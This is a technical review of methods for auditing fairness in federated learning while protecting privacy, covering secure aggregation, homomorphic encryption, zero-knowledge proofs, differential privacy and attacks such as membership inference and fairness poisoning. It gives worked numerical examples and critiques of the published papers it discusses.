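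A fairness report may reveal a client's sensitive attribute even if it doesn't name the group. In FairFed, each client submits a single number towards the equal opportunity gap. Suppose the federation contains 200 women and 450 men who repaid their loans, and each phone holds only its owner's record. If the owner repaid and the model approves them, the phone submits 1/200 for a woman and −1/450 for a man. Anyone who sees the number learns the owner's sex, the outcome and the decision. FairFed relies on secure aggregation to hide each client's number.

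The overall fairness gap can also reveal a person's sensitive attribute. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers a company whose developers are not allowed to see sensitive attributes but can ask a compliance team for the fairness gap of any model. A developer can learn one person's sex by submitting two models that differ only in their prediction for that person and comparing the gaps.

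In the example of 1,000 past loans, the approval gap is 17.5 points in men's favour. If the second model differs only in approving one borrower whom the first rejected, the gap rises to 17.67 points if the borrower is a man and falls to 17.25 if she is a woman. A developer who queries the gap for enough models can work out everyone's sex. This takes at most about as many queries as there are people, and far fewer when one group is small.

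A server that chooses the global model and receives its exact gap could carry out the attack that Hamman and colleagues studied outside federated learning, provided it knows the target's other features well enough to change only the target's decision. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because the server would still receive the exact total it needs for the attack. An audit that publishes one gap for one finished model is much safer than a training method that reports a new gap in every round.

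### Fairness metrics and membership

Fairness metrics can also help an attacker find out whether someone's record was in the training data, which is known as membership inference. This is sensitive in itself when, for example, all the training records come from patients with one disease. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, designed an attack that works as follows:

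1. The attacker learns the target model's fairness gap and generates synthetic data with a similar amount of bias.
2. It trains several "shadow" models on those data, so that they are about as unfair as the target.
3. It records how the shadow models respond to records they trained on and to records they did not.
4. It trains a classifier on these responses and uses it to judge whether a given record was in the target's training data.

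On a model trained on the Adult census dataset, the attack worked better when the shadow models' fairness was closer to the target's. Bendoukha and colleagues put the improvement at around 20% in their introduction. In their results, they give 19% when the attacker knows the equal opportunity gap and 15% when the attacker knows the demographic parity gap. The accuracies they report for equal opportunity rise from 0.5, which is random guessing, to 0.63. That is an increase of 13 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms, and neither figure matches the stated 19%. An attack with 0.63 accuracy does leak information, but its result is weak evidence about any particular person.

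Knowing a model's fairness gap can also help an attacker infer people's sensitive attributes. Bendoukha and colleagues cite work by Ferry and colleagues in which the attacker constrains its guesses about these attributes to be consistent with the known gap.

The weights in the average are another source of leakage. When Bendoukha and colleagues gave one client a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, the global model was noticeably more confident on the first client's training records, while its output on the second client's records was almost like its output on data outside the training set. A server that knows the weights can therefore tell which clients are easiest to attack. In a method such as FairFed, clients whose local gap is close to the global one get more weight, so they are more exposed.

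### Encrypting the fairness weights

Bendoukha and colleagues hide both the gaps and the weights with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Each client encrypts its parameters and its local gap. The server computes the weights and the weighted sum under encryption and returns the result to the clients, who can decrypt it only if an agreed number of them cooperate.

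The encryption scheme handles only addition and multiplication well, so Bendoukha and colleagues made two changes. They replaced an exponential in the weight formula with 1 − β(Fₖ − F)², where Fₖ is the client's gap, F is the global gap and β sets the strength of the adjustment. They also had the clients do the final division by the sum of the weights after decryption.

In tests with 10 clients, encryption added 5% to the total running time on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. It added only 2% on a set of face images, because training the larger model took up more of the time. Accuracy fell slightly because the encrypted calculations are approximate. The added time and lost accuracy look acceptable for a group of hospitals or banks. Encryption would be harder to use across a federation of phones, because the number of messages needed to set up the keys grows with roughly the square of the number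 of clients.

The problem is also less serious in FairFed's original design than Bendoukha and colleagues suggest. They describe each client as sending its local gap to the server, but Ezzeldin and colleagues hide the clients' figures with secure aggregation. The encrypted version also keeps the combined model from the server, unless a client passes it on, but the global gap enters the server's calculation unencrypted.

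### What secure aggregation removes

With secure aggregation, the server can no longer match gradients for one client or attack the last model that client returned. *PVBRF-ID* illustrates the effect of this kind of protection by having each site split its update into two random-looking parts and send them to separate servers. When a server had only one part, the correlation between the estimated and true mix of attack types dropped from 0.81 to 0.00. When the two servers pooled their parts, the attack worked as well as it did on plain updates, so the protection depends on the servers not colluding.

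The server can still see the combined model, and an attacker can test candidate attributes on it. In the regression experiment with four clients, Diana and colleagues found that a model-based attack on the final global model did at least as well as gradient matching on individual updates. For large clients, however, gradient matching did no better than chance, so doing at least as well does not show that the model-based attack worked.

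A sum also protects very little when few clients contribute. If two hospitals train a model together, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. With ten hospitals, nine would have to collude to get the tenth's update.

In a larger federation whose participants change between rounds, the server can learn about a bank by comparing the totals from rounds with and without it. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that simple linear models can recover properties of individual clients from such comparisons. It concludes that secure aggregation offers "very limited privacy guarantees in practice".

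That conclusion concerns training, in which clients contribute thousands or millions of parameters in each round. An audit of a finished model can work with only one total for each of the eight counts, so an attacker has far fewer numbers to compare.

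## Computing group totals under encryption

If every client has recorded the sensitive attribute, a fairness audit needs only sums of the clients' counts. Cryptography can produce those sums without revealing any individual client's counts, but it cannot on its own ensure that clients report the correct counts.

### Three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals share a model that flags patients who may have a disease, and an auditor wants to know whether it misses a larger share of ill women than of ill men. This is an equal opportunity audit, so it needs four counts, all from patients who turned out to be ill.

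The hospitals can hide their counts with the pairwise masks of secure aggregation, in arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000. For flagged women, A and B share 613, A and C share 275, and B and C share 842. Hospital A has 40 such women and sends 40 + 613 + 275 = 928. Hospital B has 90 and sends 90 − 613 + 842 = 319. Hospital C has 20 and sends 20 − 275 − 842, which wraps to 903. The table gives each true count, with the number the server receives in brackets:

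| Hospital | Women flagged | Women missed | Men flagged | Men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (928) | 10 (601) | 45 (442) | 5 (242) |
| B | 90 (319) | 30 (334) | 68 (429) | 12 (263) |
| C | 20 (903) | 10 (115) | 142 (384) | 28 (540) |
| Total after wrapping | 150 | 50 | 255 | 45 |

The numbers in brackets add up to the same totals as the true counts. The model finds 150 of 200 ill women (75%) and 255 of 300 ill men (85%), so the gap is 10 percentage points. The server learns the totals and the gap, but not that the model misses a third of the ill women at Hospital C.

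The wrap-around number has to be larger than any possible total, or a total of 1,150 would come out as 150. The hospitals also need fresh random masks for every audit. If Hospital A reused its masks a week later and sent 929 instead of 928, the change would reveal to the server that the hospital had one more flagged woman.

### Secret sharing and encrypted sums

Masking is enough for an auditor who only wants the totals. Secret sharing also allows calculations on the totals before anyone sees them. Each hospital splits its count into random parts and gives one part to each of several servers. With three servers, Hospital A could split its 40 flagged women into 312, 655 and 73, which add up to 1,040 and wrap at 1,000 to give 40. Hospital B could split its 90 into 508, 120 and 462, and Hospital C could split its 20 into 847, 96 and 77.

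Each server adds the parts it holds. The first gets 667 after wrapping, the second 871 and the third 612, and these add up to 2,150, which wraps to 150. No server has seen anything but random-looking numbers. The servers can also keep the three sums to themselves and continue calculating. Adding requires no contact between them, while multiplying and comparing require them to exchange messages. In this way they could work out the gap and reveal only whether it exceeds 5 points, which gives away much less than four exact totals. (If all three servers pooled their parts, they could read every hospital's counts.)

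Additively homomorphic encryption needs only one server to do the adding. In the Paillier system, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. With a toy key of 15 (real keys have 2,048 bits or more), 3 can encrypt to 53 and 5 to 193. Multiplying 53 by 193 and taking the remainder after division by 225, the square of the key, gives 104, which decrypts to 8. Each encryption mixes in a random number, so 3 also has other encryptions, and a server can't identify a count by encrypting every likely value and looking for a match.

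Anyone with the whole decryption key could read the hospitals' individual messages as well as the total, so decryption should require several hospitals to cooperate, as in the encrypted version of FairFed.

### PrivFairFL

PrivFairFL uses secret sharing to train a fairer model across phones. Its first method reweights the training records:

1. Each phone counts its records by sex and outcome, and secret-shares the four counts among the servers.
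2. The servers add up the shares and jointly generate random noise, which they add to the totals.
3. From each noisy total C(s, y), for sex s and outcome y, they calculate a weight W(s, y) = N / (4 · C(s, y)), where N is the number of records overall.
4. Each phone multiplies the loss on every record by the weight for that record's sex and outcome.

In the example of 1,000 past loans, 200 women repaid and 200 defaulted, while 450 men repaid and 150 defaulted. Without the noise, the weights would be 1.25 for all women, 0.56 for men who repaid and 1.67 for men who defaulted. Each of the four groups would then have a total weight of 250, so women would count as much as men overall and sex would no longer predict repayment in the weighted data.

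The servers have to generate the noise together, because a single server that chose the noise could subtract it and recover the exact totals. The phones could add the noise instead, but if each one added enough to protect its owner without relying on noise from the others, the total would be far less accurate.

The second method sets a separate decision threshold for each group without changing the trained model, much like the method of Hardt and colleagues. The servers compute the thresholds from secret-shared scores, outcomes and attributes, and reveal nothing else. The owner's sex is stored on the phone, so the phone can apply the right threshold without revealing which one it used.

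These methods change the model or its decisions, and the reweighting counts do not include the model's decisions, which an audit also needs. The published version of the work, *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025), adds a way to calculate group fairness measures privately across phones, so it can be used for auditing as well as training.

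The main practical obstacle is finding server operators that clients can trust not to collude. A federation of banks might persuade a regulator and a university to run one server each. A company with a keyboard app would have to bring in outsiders, because clients would have no protection from the company if it ran all the servers itself.

### SaFer-FL drops the extra servers

*Privacy-preserving and fairness-aware secure aggregation in federated learning* (El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called *SaFer-FL*. The ordinary federated learning server adds up the four counts through secure aggregation, then calculates the weights and sends them to the clients. El Bacha and colleagues criticise PrivFairFL because it needs several servers that do not collude and because its weights favour the larger group.

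The first criticism is fair, because secure aggregation can add up counts just as well and many federations already have it. The complaint includes overhead, since clients must send shares to several servers and the servers need several rounds of messages. For the counts alone, though, the overhead should be small, because with three servers each phone sends only twelve small numbers, once, before training begins. El Bacha and colleagues give formulas for how SaFer-FL's overhead grows but no measured running times for either system.

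Their second criticism does not hold up. They argue that N is mostly made up of the larger group, so the larger group still dominates training. But N is the same in all four weights, and the weights give each cell the same total, as in the loan example. SaFer-FL replaces N with

N′ = α · (records of the disadvantaged group) + β · (records of the advantaged group)

where α is the advantaged group's share of clients and β the disadvantaged group's share. If each of the 1,000 borrowers were a client with one record and women were the disadvantaged group, N′ would be 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 600 = 480. Every weight would shrink to 48% of its previous value, and the proportions between them would stay the same.

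SaFer-FL's training loss then divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels the common factor of 0.48. The new formula therefore has no effect on training as El Bacha and colleagues describe it, so any improvement over PrivFairFL must come from something else.

They tested SaFer-FL with logistic regression on two datasets, using sex as the sensitive attribute. In MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the clients were 75 users, about 32% of them women, and the model predicted whether a user would rate a film above 3. For COMPAS, the researchers divided defendants among 20 artificial clients. Lower gaps are fairer:

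| Method | MovieLens accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap | COMPAS accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 62.4% | 0.141 | 0.091 | 70.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| PrivFairFL, reweighting | 58.5% | 0.051 | 0.042 | – | – | – |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0% | 0.014 | 0.0003 | 70.4% | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 10 | 61.2% | 0.032 | 0.020 | 69.4% | 0.023 | 0.035 |
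| SaFer-FL, ε = 5 | 59.8% | 0.038 | 0.036 | 68.8% | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 0.042 | 0.001 | 68.0% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

Reweighting clearly reduced both gaps and, without noise, lowered accuracy only a little. The comparison with PrivFairFL is less informative. PrivFairFL's figures match those in its own paper for ε = 1, so they should be compared with SaFer-FL at ε = 1, where accuracy and the equalized odds gap are nearly the same. SaFer-FL's equal opportunity gap is much smaller there, but with about 24 women and no error bars, this could easily be luck. The same gap was 0.036 at ε = 5, where less noise disturbed the model.

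About 58% of the MovieLens ratings were above 3, so a model that always predicted a high rating would be right about 58% of the time and have no fairness gap. At ε = 1, both systems are barely better than such a model.

Each SaFer-FL client adds a small amount of random noise to its model update, and these amounts add up to the noise needed for differential privacy. The clients add no noise to their counts, however, so the server receives exact group totals, and the "entire pipeline" lacks the differential privacy guarantee that El Bacha and colleagues claim for it. The system also relies on a trusted dealer to generate every client's secret key and the server's, although they say it needs no trusted curator. A dealer that shared the clients' keys with the server could undo the protection.

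### Counts that are possible but false

SaFer-FL assumes that clients behave honestly. A bank that expects a bad audit has an incentive to submit a false count, and encryption makes the false count harder to notice because nobody sees it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* presents CryptoFair-FL, a system that tries to detect dishonest clients.

For a demographic parity audit, each CryptoFair-FL client counts its people by group and decision, adds noise, and encrypts the four results with Paillier. The server multiplies the encrypted counts to get encrypted totals, and a set number of clients jointly decrypt them. To catch false reports, each client also publishes two things:

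- A commitment to each count s, of the form gˢhʳ, where g and h are public numbers and r is a secret random one. The commitment hides s but prevents the client from changing it later. Multiplying the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the total.
- A range proof, which convinces the others that s lies between 0 and the client's number of records without revealing s.

If a range proof fails, the protocol stops and identifies the client. Without this check, Hospital C in the earlier example could claim 5,000 flagged women, or a negative number of missed ones, and set the federation's gap to any value it chose.

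A range proof shows only that a count is possible. Hospital C has 30 ill women, and the model flagged 20 of them. If the hospital reports that the model flagged all 30, the total for women rises to 160 of 200, or 80%, and the measured gap falls from 10 points to 5. If it also moves 15 men from "flagged" to "missed", the men's rate falls to 240 of 300, also 80%, and the gap disappears. Every reported count is within range, and the hospital's totals for women and men are correct.

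Range proofs limit how much damage a small client can do. Hospital C has 15% of the federation's ill women, so by misreporting its decisions it can only move the women's rate between 65% and 80%. This limit holds only if the other clients know how many ill women the hospital has. If the proofs only show that each count is within a range, a hospital with 200 patients could report 200 in every cell. The clients could prevent this by checking that the product of the four commitments is a commitment to the right total, but someone would still have to verify that total.

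Another weakness of CryptoFair-FL's printed algorithms is that clients commit to the exact count but encrypt the noisy one, and no step connects the two. A client could commit to an acceptable count, prove that it is in range, and then encrypt an unrelated number. Simply running the range proof on the noisy count instead would not work, because noise can push a small count below zero and an honest client would then fail.

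### What 0.231 to 0.031 measures

The main test of CryptoFair-FL used 523,740 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital dataset, divided among 30 simulated hospitals. The model predicted death within 48 hours. The demographic parity gap between White and non-White patients fell from 0.231 with federated averaging to 0.031 with CryptoFair-FL. AUROC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.872 to 0.857.

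This improvement came from training the model with a fairness penalty. Encryption and range proofs let the clients calculate the gap that the penalty uses, but they do not themselves make a model fairer. Training on pooled data with a fairness method reduced the gap to 0.018, while local corrections at each hospital reduced it only to 0.142, which fits the earlier evidence that local corrections miss part of the global gap. Demographic parity is also a doubtful goal here, as in lending, if one group arrives at intensive care more seriously ill than the other.

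The CryptoFair-FL abstract reports a "2.3× computational overhead", but the figure matches the increase in data sent. In a test with 50 clients and a model of 11.7 million parameters, federated averaging sent 4.7 gigabytes per round and CryptoFair-FL sent 10.8. Secure aggregation without a fairness check sent 9.4, so the fairness check added only about 15% to that. Over the whole training run, the ratio of CryptoFair-FL's data to federated averaging's rose to 2.4 because CryptoFair-FL took 106 rounds instead of 100.

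With 50 clients, CryptoFair-FL's verification took 82 seconds per round, or about 2.4 hours over 106 rounds. It was up to 488 times faster than a "naïve" encrypted version, but that version makes pairwise checks between clients, which are not needed to add up counts. Auditing a finished model once would require only one verification round.

### Does its lower bound on ε follow?

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* also includes a theorem about how much privacy any fairness check must give up. If the two groups have n₀ and n₁ members, it states that measuring the demographic parity gap to within a tolerance τ requires

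ε ≥ 2 / (τ · min(n₀, n₁))

The theorem is false as stated. The gap always lies between 0 and 1, so a procedure that ignores the data and always outputs 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. It reveals nothing about anyone, so its ε is 0. But with τ = 0.5 and 200 people in the smaller group, the theorem would require an ε of at least 0.02.

The proof sketch covers only tolerances smaller than 1/min(n₀, n₁), which is roughly how much one person can change the gap. With 200 people in the smaller group, the tolerance must be below half a percentage point, so the sketch does not cover an audit with a tolerance of 5 points.

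The last step in the appendix doesn't work even for small tolerances. Telling two datasets apart with an advantage of τ · min(n₀, n₁) supposedly requires an ε of at least 2 divided by that advantage. Under this formula, the minimum ε falls as the advantage grows, but a procedure that separates two datasets more clearly must have a larger ε.

A weaker bound of the same general form is possible if the theorem also specifies how often the answer must be right. Suppose a procedure must be within 5 points at least 90% of the time, and the smaller group has 200 members. Changing the decisions for 21 of them can shift the gap by 10.5 points, so no answer is within 5 points of both the old gap and the new one. The procedure must therefore give an answer within 5 points of the old gap with probability at least 0.9 on the original data and at most 0.1 on the changed data. Differential privacy lets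 this probability change by a factor of at most e^ε for each changed record, so e^(21ε) must be at least 9, and ε at least 0.105. The theorem's formula gives 0.2 for the same case. Privacy does reduce accuracy more as groups get smaller, but the theorem's proof does not establish by how much.

### Fairness poisoning

A dishonest client can also attack the model itself. In fairness poisoning, a client trains its copy to treat groups differently while keeping it accurate, so a server that looks for inaccurate updates won't detect the attack. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Kasyap and colleagues in which a single malicious client raised the demographic parity gap by up to 90% and FairFed did not contain the attack.

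Fairis gives less weight to clients with larger gaps. If Fₖ is client k's local equal opportunity gap, as an absolute value between 0 and 1, its weight in the average is

ωₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

where η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose an attacker's model has a gap of 0.85 and two honest clients have gaps of 0.22. With η = 1.01, the attacker gets 0.16/1.74, or 9% of the weight, instead of a third. Because η is greater than 1, even a client with the maximum gap keeps some weight, so the people in its data still have some influence on the model.

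The server also limits the size of every update, since a client with little weight could otherwise compensate by sending a huge one. To enforce this limit, the server must see each client's update separately or have some other way to check its size, and plain secure aggregation provides neither. The server also receives each client's gap unencrypted.

Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis with three clients, one of them malicious. The table shows some of the results for η = 1.01. An equal share of the weight would be 0.333:

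| Dataset | Strength of attack | Attacker's difference in accuracy from an honest run | Attacker's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.198 |
| Taiwan credit | 1 | 0.038 | 0.152 |
| German credit | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.224 |
| Adult | 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.335 |
| Adult | 2 | 0.201 | 0.183 |

On the Taiwanese data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight to 41% below an equal share, even when the attack changed accuracy by only half a percentage point. On Adult, it gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share in the weaker attack, because the honest clients' models were also very unfair and the attacker's did not stand out. Reducing the attacker's weight did not reliably make the honest clients' models fairer. They improved slightly on the German data but not on Adult.

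In FairFed, an attacker can instead gain weight by bringing its own gap close to the global gap. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this can work but find that it achieves little. On the German data, the attacker's weight rose only from 0.342 to 0.349, and the attacker had to give up about four fifths of the bias it could have injected. If the honest clients are fair, an attacker can match the global gap only by becoming fair too.

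All of Fairis's guarantees depend on clients reporting their gaps honestly. Trivedi and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check the main proofs, but honest reporting is a premise of those proofs. An attacker trying to sabotage the model seems unlikely to report honestly. The attacker with a gap of 0.85 could report 0, which would give it a weight of 1.01/2.59, or 39%. That is more than it would get if the server ignored fairness.

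Fairis can also get the wrong result when clients report their local gaps honestly. The Lean proofs include a case in which every client has a gap of 0 and the pooled gap is 0.98. The original FairFed would detect this because it calculates the pooled gap from the clients' counts. Trivedi and colleagues write that FairFed could not detect it, which is true of the version they tested, because that version averages the local gaps.

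### Proofs about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It can prove more than that a number falls within a range. Hospital C could commit to its patient records and then prove that its four counts are what the global model produces on those records. The hospital could then no longer move ten women from "missed" to "flagged" when it fills in its report, and would have to falsify the records before committing to them.

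Such a proof certifies that a model is fair on a particular dataset. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes two ways to cheat that the proof does not prevent. In data forging, a company puts together a dataset on which its model looks fair. In model switching, it proves that one model is fair but uses another for its customers.

In their remedy, each customer who asks for a decision also gives the auditor a commitment to the query, so the company can't alter or replace it afterwards. The auditor later picks a random sample of these queries, and the company proves that the certified model answered them and treated the groups alike. The sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of customers. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, the audit took 9.7 seconds per query, and customers waited only about 0.23 seconds.

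This would suit a lender whose customers apply online. It suits a hospital less well, because staff enter the records and patients never submit a query. It also requires each query to include the sensitive attribute, so the earlier problems with refusals and false answers remain. A commitment prevents later changes to an answer, but it cannot establish that the answer was true.

In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on a model's unfairness without using a dataset. They calculate it from the model's parameters and two kinds of summary statistics: how much each feature's average differs between the groups, and how far individuals can be from their group's average. The parameters stay secret, and the statistics can come from a census. Proving the limit took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, which Zhang and colleagues estimate is about 10,000 times faster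 than earlier methods.

This is consistent with the finding that parameters alone don't determine the gap, because the statistics supply information about the population. If the statistics come from a national census and a bank's applicants differ from the national population, a valid proof may not apply to that bank. The limit also concerns each group's average score, which equals its approval rate only if the model approves people at random with a probability equal to their score. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If all women score 0.49 and all men 0.51, the average scores differ by 0.02, but the lender approves every man and no women.

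In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested proofs of a demographic parity gap on real US mortgage applications from 2022. A single proof could not handle enough records, so they split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved each one in under four seconds. The combined gap was within 0.0029 of the gap in the full test data.

Uddin and colleagues found that the software had treated a placeholder code in the data as a real number, which distorted the fairness gap. A proof cannot detect such an error, because the calculation on the wrong number is still correct. They fixed the problem by publishing their rules for cleaning the data, so that an examiner can check the rules along with the proof.

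To stop a bank from choosing favourable records, the method requires it to commit to its records before a random number selects which ones to test. In a real audit the examiner would supply that number, but the experiments used a fixed, published one. A proof that the bank followed the selection has been designed but not implemented. Even a full implementation could not detect applications that the bank left out before committing.

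The surest way to catch false records is to compare some of them with an outside source. Suppose Hospital C altered 25 of its 200 records of ill patients to make the gap disappear. If it has already committed to all 200, an inspector who checks 20 at random against the patients' files has about a 94% chance of finding at least one altered record. The other 180 patients' records would stay private.

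## Adding noise to protect individuals, and what it costs the audit

Encryption hides each client's counts, but the auditor still receives exact totals, and comparing two of them can expose a person. Adding random noise prevents this but makes the audit less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the size of the groups and on who adds the noise.

### Two audits that differ by one borrower

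In the earlier example of 1,000 past loans, the model approved 47.5% of women and 65% of men. Suppose one borrower asks the lender to delete their record, and the auditor repeats the audit on the other 999. If the auditor publishes all eight counts both times, exactly one count falls by one, which reveals the borrower's sex, whether they repaid and what the model decided.

Publishing only the gap in approval rates barely helps. It was 17.50 percentage points in the first audit, and the second figure depends on who left:

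| Borrower who left | New gap |
|---|---|
| Approved woman | 17.63 |
| Rejected woman | 17.38 |
| Approved man | 17.44 |
| Rejected man | 17.61 |

If a whole bank leaves the federation between two audits, the difference between the totals is that bank's complete table.

A common precaution is to refuse audits of very small groups. LinkedIn's system for comparing how its ranking models treat racial groups enforces a minimum population size (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). But a group of 400 women and the same group with one woman removed would both pass a minimum of 100, and subtracting one result from the other could reveal that woman's data. LinkedIn therefore combines the minimum with other protections, including noise.

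### Noise added once to the total

The standard method, from Dwork and colleagues, draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b sets the spread. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the probability of publishing any given value changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b = 1/ε makes this limit e^ε, the largest factor that differential privacy allows.

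This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, regardless of group size. If a model approved 30 people in a group of 50, the published count could easily be 16 or 44, making the approval rate appear to be 32% or 88% instead of 60%. If it approved 30,000 out of 50,000, an error of 14 would change the rate by 0.03 percentage points.

The table compares this noise with ordinary chance error, which the rate has anyway if the auditor treats the group as a sample of future applicants. Both are standard deviations in percentage points, for a true rate of 60%:

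| People in the group | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Chance error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 6.9 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Above roughly 800 people, the noise matters less than chance.

Each borrower falls into only one of the eight cells, so an auditor can add this noise to all eight counts and the total privacy loss is still only ε = 0.1. For the 1,000 loans, the noise in the approval gap then has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the 17.5-point gap would still be visible. The equal opportunity gap is only 5 points and relies on just 200 women who repaid, so its noise is about 6 points, enough to hide the gap or reverse its direction. At ε = 1, that noise falls to 0.6 points, and the audit can measure both gaps.

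To add noise only once, clients can either trust an auditor with the exact totals or have several servers generate the noise inside the encrypted computation, as in PrivFairFL.

### What repeated audits cost

Each time an auditor publishes the same count with fresh noise, individuals lose some protection, because anyone can average the published values. A lender that runs an audit every quarter for ten years publishes 40 noisy versions of the count. If the underlying count has not changed, averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to about 2.

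Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε of every release. Forty audits at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 4, which raises the permitted factor from 1.1 to 55. An auditor who wants to keep the ten-year total at 1 can use only ε = 0.025 per audit, which gives the noise on each count a standard deviation of 57. More refined accounting gives somewhat lower totals when there are many releases. A training method such as FairFed, which measures the gap in every round, uses up its privacy budget much faster. With a total ε of 1 for 100 rounds, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 141.

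Hamman and colleagues showed that exact answers to fairness queries can reveal people's sex, and worked out how much noise to add to the gap to prevent this. In the worst case, a group has only two members, and relabelling one person can change the gap by about 0.5, or 50 percentage points. With enough Laplace noise to cover this case, the answer to even a single query about the 1,000 loans at ε = 1 would be off by more than 35 points half of the time.

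Their own method adjusts the noise to the actual group sizes, with a correction so that the amount of noise does not reveal anything. It would be off by more than 2.5 points half the time. With ten queries instead of one, the noise from either method is ten times as large.

For a single audit, adding noise to the counts works better than both. At ε = 1, an auditor who adds Laplace noise to the four counts of approved and rejected women and men, and calculates the gap from the noisy counts, gets an error of about 0.6 points. Relabelling one person changes two counts, and this error figure allows for that.

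A good design can also make one privacy budget cover many questions. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* presents FDP-Fair, a method that searches for approval thresholds that keep the demographic parity gap below a chosen limit. FDP-Fair sorts people's scores into 1,024 narrow bins and publishes noisy counts for those bins, for 512 bins twice as wide, for 256 twice as wide again, and so on. Each person appears in one bin at each of the ten levels, so the budget is split across ten sets of counts, rather than the 1,024 parts needed to test each possible threshold separately. The number of people above any threshold can be estimated by adding at most ten noisy counts.

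LinkedIn's system adds noise mainly to protect members across repeated runs, and relies on encryption and prompt deletion for most of the protection within a run. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Before each run, the system replaces 5.26% of these answers with another category at random, which corresponds to ε = 4.5. Osoba and colleagues place this value, which allows a factor of about 90, at the high end of what researchers consider a strong guarantee on its own.

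The system deletes the altered answers after each run. If it draws new ones for the next run, the two runs together have an ε of 9. Storing and reusing the altered answers would keep ε at 4.5, but Osoba and colleagues rejected this because they did not want a lasting table that links members to a race, especially one containing deliberate errors.

### Noise added by every client

Clients that trust neither the auditor nor a set of servers can add noise to their counts before sending them. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of clients. If ten hospitals each add noise with a standard deviation of 14, the total is typically off by about 45. For a group of 5,000 patients, that is 0.9 percentage points, which could be acceptable in most audits.

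The error is much larger with phones, because each phone has to add enough noise to hide one person's data. If 100,000 phones each add noise of 14 to a count that is either 0 or 1, the total is off by about 4,500. In a group of 50,000 women, this shifts the rate by 9 percentage points. Adding the same noise once to the total would shift it by 0.03 points.

Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, designed a more economical method for phones. They measure a performance gap, which is the difference between two groups' average performance when each phone tests the global model on its owner's data. The performance figure also needs protection, because if the model works badly for one group, a low figure suggests that the owner belongs to it. Adding noise to the group and the figure independently would destroy the connection between them that the audit is supposed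 to measure. Their method works as follows:

1. Each phone has a group, say women or men, and a performance value v between −1 and 1. It reports the true group with probability a = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the other group otherwise.
2. If the group flipped, the phone sets v to 0, since it doesn't know how well the model works for the other group.
3. The phone turns v into either +1 or −1, choosing +1 with probability (1 + v)/2, so that the average is still v.
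4. It keeps that value with probability b, which also equals e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and reverses it otherwise.
5. The server adds up the values reported under each group and divides by a(2b − 1)n, where n is the group's true size.

Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the model's performance is 0.8 on every woman's phone. At ε = 1.86, a and b are both about 0.865. On average, 865 women report their true group, and their values add up to about 506. On average, 135 men also report "woman", but their values are random and average zero. Dividing 506 by 0.865 × 0.73 × 1,000, or about 632, gives the true performance of 0.8.

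The server needs to know n for this. Juarez and Korolova suggest that a rough figure is good enough, but a server that overestimated the number of women by 50% would calculate a performance of 0.53 instead of 0.8. The server can estimate n from the reported groups because it knows how often phones flip them. With 100,000 phones split evenly, that estimate is typically within about 0.3%.

### How many phones it takes

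The table gives the smallest ε at which Juarez and Korolova can guarantee, with 99% probability, that the measured gap is within a given distance of the true one. It assumes two groups of equal size:

| Clients | Error below 0.1 | Error below 0.01 | Error below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | – | – |
| 1 million | 0.63 | – | – |
| 10 million | 0.23 | 1.86 | – |
| 100 million | 0.08 | 0.63 | – |
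| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.86 |

At ε = 1.86, an error below 0.01, or one percentage point, requires ten million clients. With 100,000 clients, the same ε guarantees only an error below 0.1, so an audit could miss a gap of five points. A dash means no value of ε is enough, because turning each value into +1 or −1 also adds randomness. A second version of the method skips this step and adds Laplace noise to the value instead, but with 100,000 clients it needs an ε of 17.89 to get the error below 0.01, and an ε that large gives hardly any protection.

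Large companies have this many users. Juarez and Korolova cite half a billion active users of Apple's Siri in 2018 and more than a billion installations of Google's keyboard.

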